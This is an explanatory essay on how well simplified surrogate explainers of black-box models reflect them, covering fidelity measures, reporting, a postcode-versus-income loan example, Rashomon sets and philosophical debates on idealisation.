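A short explainer can also lose very little fidelity. Tredowicz and colleagues' scorecards averaged 98.4% balanced fidelity across 20 randomly chosen classes of photographs, and nearly all the scorecards used four to six kinds of region. A flexible neural network that could combine the regions in more complicated ways reached 98.9%. These results are from the easy comparison with random photographs, so the scorecards might lose more on harder comparisons.

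Local explainers also improve the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity by covering a smaller range of inputs. In an example from Poyiadzi and colleagues, a seven-leaf tree matches a black box on 92% of points spread over the whole range. A smaller tree could reach the same 92% on one part of that range.

A more complex black box worsens the trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity and its fidelity. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained neural networks with increasing numbers of layers, the R² of linear local explainers fell sharply. Ordinary decision trees stopped improving or got worse once the network had two or three layers, while their softened trees kept a high R².

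*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input. The paper measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same answers. An explanation with no errors would be such a program, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one. But a two-question tree may exactly reproduce a neural network with a million parameters, and by this measure the tree would not be simpler than the network. The proof also sets no minimum above one for the number of errors. A much shorter explanation might be wrong on one input in a billion or one in three, and only testing can show which.

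### How much fidelity is enough

In an example from Molnar's textbook, a support vector machine, a type of model that is hard to interpret, predicted how many bicycles a company would rent out each day. A small decision tree fitted to those predictions had an R² of 0.77, which Molnar describes as quite close but not perfect. In a second example, a random forest predicted women's probability of cervical cancer, and a tree fitted to its predictions had an R² of only 0.2. Molnar advises against putting much weight on that tree when drawing conclusions about the forest.

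With an R² of 0.2, the tree's squared error is 80% of the error from always guessing the forest's average prediction, so its typical error is still √0.8, or 89%, of the typical error from that constant guess. For the bicycle tree, the corresponding figure is 48%. Both trees can be drawn as simple diagrams with a few branches, and a reader couldn't tell from the diagrams that one of the trees barely describes its black box.

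The poor fit may be partly due to the tree's size. Molnar limited the tree to a depth of 2 for the cancer example, which is also the default in the software he used, according to R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model*. An analyst who gets a poor fit can try a deeper tree or another type of explainer. If no readable model fits well, the analyst should report that instead of presenting the tree as an explanation.

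Molnar leaves open whether the minimum R² should be 50%, 80% or 99%. Burger also rejects a universal threshold, because the acceptable error depends on how people will use the explanation. The analyst can sometimes work out a threshold from the purpose. Suppose an auditor wants to use an explainer to estimate, to within 5 points, the approval rate of a group that makes up 10% of applicants. To guarantee this from overall fidelity alone, the auditor would need 99.5%, since 0.005/0.10 is 0.05. It would be much easier to skip the explainer, query the black box about members of that group and count the approvals.

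Readers' satisfaction with an explanation is not a good guide to how much fidelity is enough. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a study in which students saw simplified decision trees as fairer than explanations of complex models, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased.

### What to report

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, propose a minimum checklist for reporting such explanations. It covers the data, the type of explainer and its settings, measures of fidelity, variation between repeated runs, computing limits and known failures. They also recommend identifying the regions where a global explainer is unreliable. Burger advises choosing the intended population first and testing on instances not used in fitting. He would report fidelity separately from other checks, such as whether invented instances could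 occur in reality, because combining them into one score requires judging their relative importance.

For a tree that explains a bank's loan decisions, a short report could contain the following (invented) details:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Black box | Version of 2 March, hard labels, same answer on 99% of repeated queries |
| Explainer | Decision tree with three questions |
| Test instances | 1,000 randomly chosen applications from April, none used to fit or choose the tree |
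| Fidelity | 92% (95% interval: 90.3% to 93.7%) |
| Reference | "Always refuse" matches 70%, so the tree's skill is 0.73 |
| Fidelity by the black box's answer | 95% of 700 refusals, 85% of 300 approvals |
| Group with the lowest fidelity | Applicants under 25: 64 of 80 match, or 80% (roughly 71% to 89%) |
| Direction of errors in that group | Black box approves 40%, tree approves 25% |

If the analyst compares many groups, the one with the lowest measured fidelity will probably look worse than it is, because its score is likely to be low partly by chance. The analyst can check by running a new sample of applicants under 25 through both the black box and the tree. If fidelity is still close to 80%, the bank should not use the tree to explain decisions to young applicants.

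## Why matching outputs do not show how the black box decides

People who ask for an explanation of a black box usually want to know how it decides, and high fidelity can seem to tell them. The inference runs through four claims:

1. The explainer gives the same answers as the black box on the test instances.
2. So it gives the same answers on all the inputs that matter.
3. So it depends on the same features.
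4. So it reaches its answers in the same way.

An analyst can measure the first claim directly. To check the second, the analyst also needs test instances that cover the inputs of interest, including groups too small to affect an average much.

More test instances, or better-chosen ones, can reveal disagreements that the first test missed. The analyst may need to query the black box with inputs that never occur in real data to find out which features it uses, but no query can show how it computes its outputs.

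### An income rule for a black box that uses postcodes

Suppose a bank's black box approves applicants from the north of a town and refuses those from the south. It also receives each applicant's income band but ignores it. Everyone in the north has a high income and everyone in the south has a low one.

| Postcode | Income band | Applicants in the data | Black box's answer | Income rule's answer |
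|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | high | 60 | approve | approve |
| South | low | 40 | refuse | refuse |
| North | low | 0 | **approve** | **refuse** |
| South | high | 0 | **refuse** | **approve** |

A tree that splits on income matches the black box for all 100 applicants, even though the black box decides by postcode. It would also match for the next 1,000 applicants from the same town, so testing it on held-out applicants would not reveal the mistake. A tree that splits on postcode matches equally well, and the fitting software may choose between the two by the order of the columns in the data. If the bank relies on the income tree, it will tell a refused applicant from the south that her income is too low, but she could double her income, apply again and still be refused.

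Two more queries expose the error. The analyst resubmits her application with a high income and the same postcode, and the black box still refuses it. The analyst then restores her low income and changes only the postcode, and the black box approves it. If the black box always gives the same answer to the same application, the new postcode must have caused the approval.

Changing one feature at a time can still miss a dependence. Suppose another bank approves anyone who lives in the north or has a high income. If an applicant meets both conditions, changing only the postcode or only the income leaves the approval in place. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that neither feature matters, but changing both together leads to a refusal. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs to try and more than a million combinations in all. Showing that a feature makes a difference is therefore much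 easier than showing that it never does.

Rudin thinks ProPublica may have made a mistake of this kind in its investigation of COMPAS, a US score for predicting re-arrest. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

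An explainer can give weight to a feature the black box ignores, even when it is trained on every feature the black box uses. Suppose a black box scores defendants without using race, and its score falls steeply with age among young people and then levels off. A straight line fits this curve badly, so a linear explainer can reduce its errors by giving some weight to race, which is correlated with age in the data. Someone who has only a file of past scores cannot resubmit a defendant with a different race to check whether the black box uses it.

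In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still leave out the features that make a black box objectionable, because correlated features can take their place. They also find that high-fidelity explanations can mislead even experts in law and criminal justice into trusting a black box they would otherwise reject.

### Do models with similar answers rely on the same evidence?

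Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured agreement on answers and agreement on evidence separately. They compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. To measure agreement on answers, they correlated the models' log-odds. To measure agreement on evidence, they deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt, recorded the change in each model's log-odds, and correlated those changes. The table shows the median squared correlation (r²) over pairs of models, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

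| Questions included | Agreement on answers | Agreement on which sentences mattered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Holding the correct answer fixed removes most of the gap in the top row, where the models seem to agree much more on the answers than on the reasons for them. As in the earlier comparison of Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, much of the correlation between answers comes from the models tending toward the same answer on each question. Measuring the effect of deleting a sentence compares a question with a shorter version of itself, so this shared tendency cancels out.

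The last two rows reverse the order, but they are hard to interpret because they include only questions that both models answer correctly. This restriction narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present these rows only as a diagnostic.

Models that largely agreed on the answers often responded differently when the same sentence was removed. Their agreement on evidence had a median r² of 0.451. Chlenski and colleagues estimate that random variation would have allowed 0.913 or more, while shuffling the effects of the sentences gave 0.175. For single words, agreement on evidence fell to 0.168, while agreement on answers stayed at 0.719.

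These stand-in models differ from the usual explainer because their developers trained them independently, without fitting one to another's answers. A model fitted to the black box's answers might respond to deletions more like the black box does, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. An analyst can still run the same test on any explainer by changing an input and comparing how the two models' outputs change. The income rule in the postcode example would fail because its answer changes with income and never with postcode, while the black box does the opposite.

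The reliability of a stand-in model also varied from prompt to prompt. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen correctly identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for a random guess and 63% for choosing the sentence by its word overlap. In the other two-thirds, it did so 47% of the time. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the reliable cases.

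### Two programs with the same answers

Controlled changes show that the first bank's black box depends on the postcode. They don't show what it does with the postcode. Suppose the bank could be running either of these programs:

- **Program A** contains a list of approved postcodes. It approves the applicant if the postcode is on the list.
- **Program B** contains the average income for each postcode, which is 42,000 in the north and 24,000 in the south. It looks up the applicant's postcode and approves if the average is above 30,000.

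Two programs, A and B, can give the same answer to every possible application but compute it differently. An analyst who submitted every application to both would collect identical relabelled data, so any method that uses only those answers must produce the same explanation for both, apart from random variation in the fitting. If the explanation describes how A works, it is wrong about B.

An applicant who wants to know what would change today's decision doesn't need to know which program the bank uses, because moving north would work under both and earning more wouldn't help under either. But a regulator might well care that program B bases decisions on neighbours' incomes, whereas the bank could have had any reason for writing program A. The programs may also behave differently after an update. If average income in the south rises to 31,000 and the bank enters the new figure, program B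 starts approving applicants there, while program A keeps refusing them.

Some differences between programs don't matter to anyone. For example, an engineer can renumber the units inside a neural network, along with their connections, without changing any of its answers. Whether two systems "decide in the same way" therefore depends on which differences people care about, and the analyst has to specify those differences before anyone can test the claim.

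Reading the code would settle the question for these two programs. Examining a neural network's internals gives the analyst more evidence, as J-Miner's internal variables did, but similarities between models' internals can also mislead. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. Average attention was very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention scores barely predicted which deletions would affect another model's answer (median r² of 0.002).

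### When the evidence doesn't single out one explanation

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the kind of data available could, in principle, determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of AI systems. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses tested many regions of the brain without correcting for chance, so some regions seemed to respond to emotion.

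The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate model and defines the task of finding one by three choices:

- μ, the queries the explanation should answer and how much weight each one gets
- *E*, the set of explanations the analyst is willing to consider
- *D*, the measure of error on one query

The error of an explanation *e* is its average over the queries:

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(system's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*), with *q* drawn from μ

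The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in *E* has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the analyst has declared unimportant.

In the postcode example, *D* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the queries are the town's real applicants, the income rule and the postcode rule both have an error of 0, so the task is not identifiable. If the analyst draws 10% of the queries from the two missing combinations, the income rule's error rises to 0.10 while the postcode rule's stays at 0, so the analyst can tell the two rules apart.

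The analyst could also break the tie by narrowing *E*. Suppose the analyst leaves out postcodes, perhaps because a real city has hundreds of them and the tree would be unreadable. The income rule is then the only explanation in *E* with no errors on the real applicants. The task is now identifiable, but its unique solution uses the wrong feature. A unique answer is only as good as the assumptions that made it unique, so the paper recommends that researchers report all three choices.

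The analyst cannot tell Programs A and B apart by submitting applications. Telling them apart would require knowing, for example, what the answer would be if the stored average for the south were 31,000, and only someone with access to the program could make that change.

Even with full access to the model, several explanations may remain possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for systems in which several causes are each sufficient for the same result, like the bank that approves anyone with a northern postcode or a high income. Large neural networks often contain redundant pathways, so removing one may not change the output because another takes over. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for these cases.

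The paper also recommends comparing each finding with a null model, a version of the system or data that lacks the structure the analyst hopes to find. For example, one can run the same analysis on a network with random parameters. The paper reports that a simple classifier had some success predicting the sentiment of film-review sentences from the internal states of such a network, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

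A simple way to catch an explainer that matches the black box's answers by luck is to shuffle those answers among the instances and fit the explainer again. If there were no real pattern, the chance that the original explainer would fit better than all of 20 explainers fitted to shuffled answers would be at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

Comparing the fit with that on shuffled answers doesn't reveal the problem with the income rule, which matches 100% of the real answers, while a rule fitted to shuffled ones would usually match about 60%. Confidence intervals have the same limitation. They show how much an estimate might change with a new sample of applicants, but the income rule and the postcode rule would fit a new sample from this town equally well. The paper therefore recommends that analysts report every explanation that ties for the best fit, not just the one their software returned.

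### Sets of equally good explanations

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes several forms of the effect, including explanation multiplicity, in which several explanations of the same case seem equally plausible. Much recent research compares explanations of different classifiers, which is a different problem from explaining one fixed black box in several ways.

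In an example from Li, a known formula generates 10,000 credit scores from four features, and five models of several kinds learn to predict the scores with low error. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, produces different importance figures for each model. For two of the models, it ranks late payments above the share of available credit in use, the reverse of their order in the formula.

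The disagreement is fairly mild, since all five models put the same two features first and second, and the two that swapped places had nearly equal true importance, at 24 and 25. Each model's figures might also be correct for that model, because the models had learned slightly different functions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), the explanations of similarly accurate neural networks varied most when the networks started training from different random parameters. If a bank uses one network, it has no reason to distrust that network's explanation just because another equally accurate network would have a different one.

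In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) altered features and watched the predictions to test whether differences between explanations reflect real differences between models. They trained 85 models to predict house prices in California and 85 to predict the quality of red wine. They kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 house-price models and 27 wine models, and explained each with SHAP and LIME.

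SHAP gave different top features for two models in 10% to 12% of the comparisons. In those cases, each model should have been especially sensitive to its own top feature, but this happened only 24% of the time for house prices and 34% for wine. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

LIME, in contrast, named the same top feature for nearly every pair of models. One feature may really dominate, or fitting a straight line may hide differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave this open. So neither agreement nor disagreement between explanations is good evidence about the models until someone tests them by altering the features.

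An analyst with one black box faces the same ambiguity when several explainers fit equally well, as with Burger's local explainers and the one-question loan trees. The analyst can show readers this ambiguity by presenting the whole set of explainers, which some tree solvers make possible.

A set of models that all fit the black box's recorded predictions can still leave out how it decides, because they all come from the class of models the analyst chose. If that class excludes postcodes, no explanation in the set will include them, even if the black box relies on postcodes.

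### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explainer matched the black box on every input, people could use the explainer instead. An explainer that people use alongside a black box must therefore be inaccurate on some inputs. Rudin adds that if the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, so people can't trust the explanations or use them as a reason to trust the black box.

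The first part of this argument assumes that the person who wants the explanation can replace the black box, but a refused applicant can't make the bank change its classifier. If the classifier is a short formula that the bank keeps secret, an outsider's decision tree could match it perfectly and still be useful. Rudin's conclusion is more convincing for a complicated model whose owner could switch to a simpler one.

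Once the bank has made a decision, the analyst can check whether the explainer's output matches the black box's, so the applicant doesn't have to wonder whether her case is among the 10% where the two differ. But a match doesn't show that the explainer gives the right reason. The income rule matches the black box for every applicant in the town and gives the wrong reason for all of them. Rudin's objection that an explainer may use "completely different features" is therefore more serious than her objection about the 10%.

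Her remedy is to use a readable model from the start. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts her criticism but notes that this is no longer possible in many areas, because organisations have built their services around language models that a decision tree can't replace. Leonelli adds that a person who challenges a LIME explanation challenges only an approximation of the model. For example, an applicant from the south who proved she had a high income would refute the bank's explanation, but the black box would still refuse her.

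### Are explainers like idealised scientific models?

Other critics go further than Rudin. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises their view that such explanations are rationalisations, which match the black box's reasoning only by chance. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the best version of this objection that he can construct:

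1. Explainers compute a different function from the black box.
2. Explainers do not match the black box's answers perfectly.
3. An explainer with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. Therefore, explainers don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount. It treats the molecules as if they didn't interact, which is false, and its predictions are only approximately right, but students who learn it still understand something about gases. Biologists similarly use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

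Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and gives three signs that distinguish them from mistakes. They make the model simple enough to understand, mark what makes no difference, and direct attention to the causal pattern of interest. He finds all three in LIME. It replaces a complicated function with a weighted sum. It greys out the parts of a photograph that had little influence on the answer. It also considers only small changes to a case, which focuses the explanation on changes that a loan applicant might be able to make.

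This reply shows that a false model can provide understanding, but not that any particular explainer does. Fleisher concedes that current methods may be poorly supported in many of their uses, partly because LIME and SHAP can name different features for the same decision. He also holds that if a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, income must really have driven the decision. The income rule has two of the signs of an idealisation, because it is simple and leaving out the postcode marks it as irrelevant, but it fails Fleisher's own requirement for a loan explanation.

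Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tells good idealisations from bad ones using a theory on which an idealisation may distort only things that make no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this standard because interactions between molecules hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can confirm this by adding terms for the interactions and checking that each contributes almost nothing.

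Her example of a bad idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it.

Sullivan then considers how to test an explainer *e* of a black box *b*:

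- **Map:** *e*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) for every input *x*. This is perfect fidelity.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explainer treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's answer unchanged.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with at least a chosen probability.

The income rule passes the map test on the town's real applicants. It fails the elimination test because it leaves out the postcode, and changing the postcode reverses the black box's output. Like the Dutch model, the rule distorts the factor that makes the difference. The elimination test is also easier to apply than a test of every input, since the analyst can check one decision at a time.

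Sullivan judged that LIME and SHAP did not reliably meet these standards, but in 2024 she knew of no experiment that tested elimination. Spieker and colleagues came close to testing it, but they altered features instead of removing them. Between 26% and 33% of the features that SHAP or LIME rated as nearly irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. With random importance ratings, the figure was 100%. The ratings were therefore more informative than random ones, but readers who ignored every low-rated feature would often have been wrong. Spieker and colleagues add that every feature may matter somewhat in these datasets, and a ranking has to put some of them last.

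The comparison with science shows that an explainer can simplify and still be useful. But physicists trust the gas law because they know what it leaves out and have measured when that matters. An analyst needs the same kind of evidence about an explainer, and high fidelity on familiar instances is only part of it.

### What the analyst can still claim

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a more modest aim for explainers. It draws on constructive empiricism, a position in the philosophy of science on which a theory must fit the observations but need not describe the hidden processes behind them. An explainer must likewise reproduce every answer the analyst has recorded, without any claim that its rules are the ones the black box follows. This standard is stricter than usual practice, which tolerates some disagreement on recorded answers, but looser in that it guarantees nothing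 about inputs nobody has tried.

The income rule meets this standard until the analyst tests a high-income applicant from the south. The black box refuses the applicant but the rule predicts approval, so the analyst has to revise the rule.

Rudin suggests calling models trained on a black box's predictions "summaries of predictions" or trends rather than explanations. The sentence "The bank approved the high earners and refused the low earners" is true of all 100 applicants, whether or not the black box uses their income. A regulator who wants to know who gets loans in the town can rely on it. If the rule doesn't match every decision, the analyst can still say, for example, that it matches about 95% of decisions on applicants like those tested.

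To support a claim about which features the black box uses, an analyst needs to change one feature at a time and check whether the decisions change. For example, the analyst could resubmit all 100 applications to the black box, first changing only the postcode and then only the income. If the postcode change reversed every decision and the income change reversed none, the analyst would have evidence from the black box itself rather than from the explainer. The analyst can still use the explainer to choose which features to change. Bastani and colleagues used their tree to find a suspected flaw in the diabetes model, then confirmed it in the model itself.

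These 200 queries show that applicants from the south would have received loans with a northern postcode, but they still don't show how the bank reaches its decisions. The regulator has to ask the bank for its program to find out whether it uses the postcode to estimate income.
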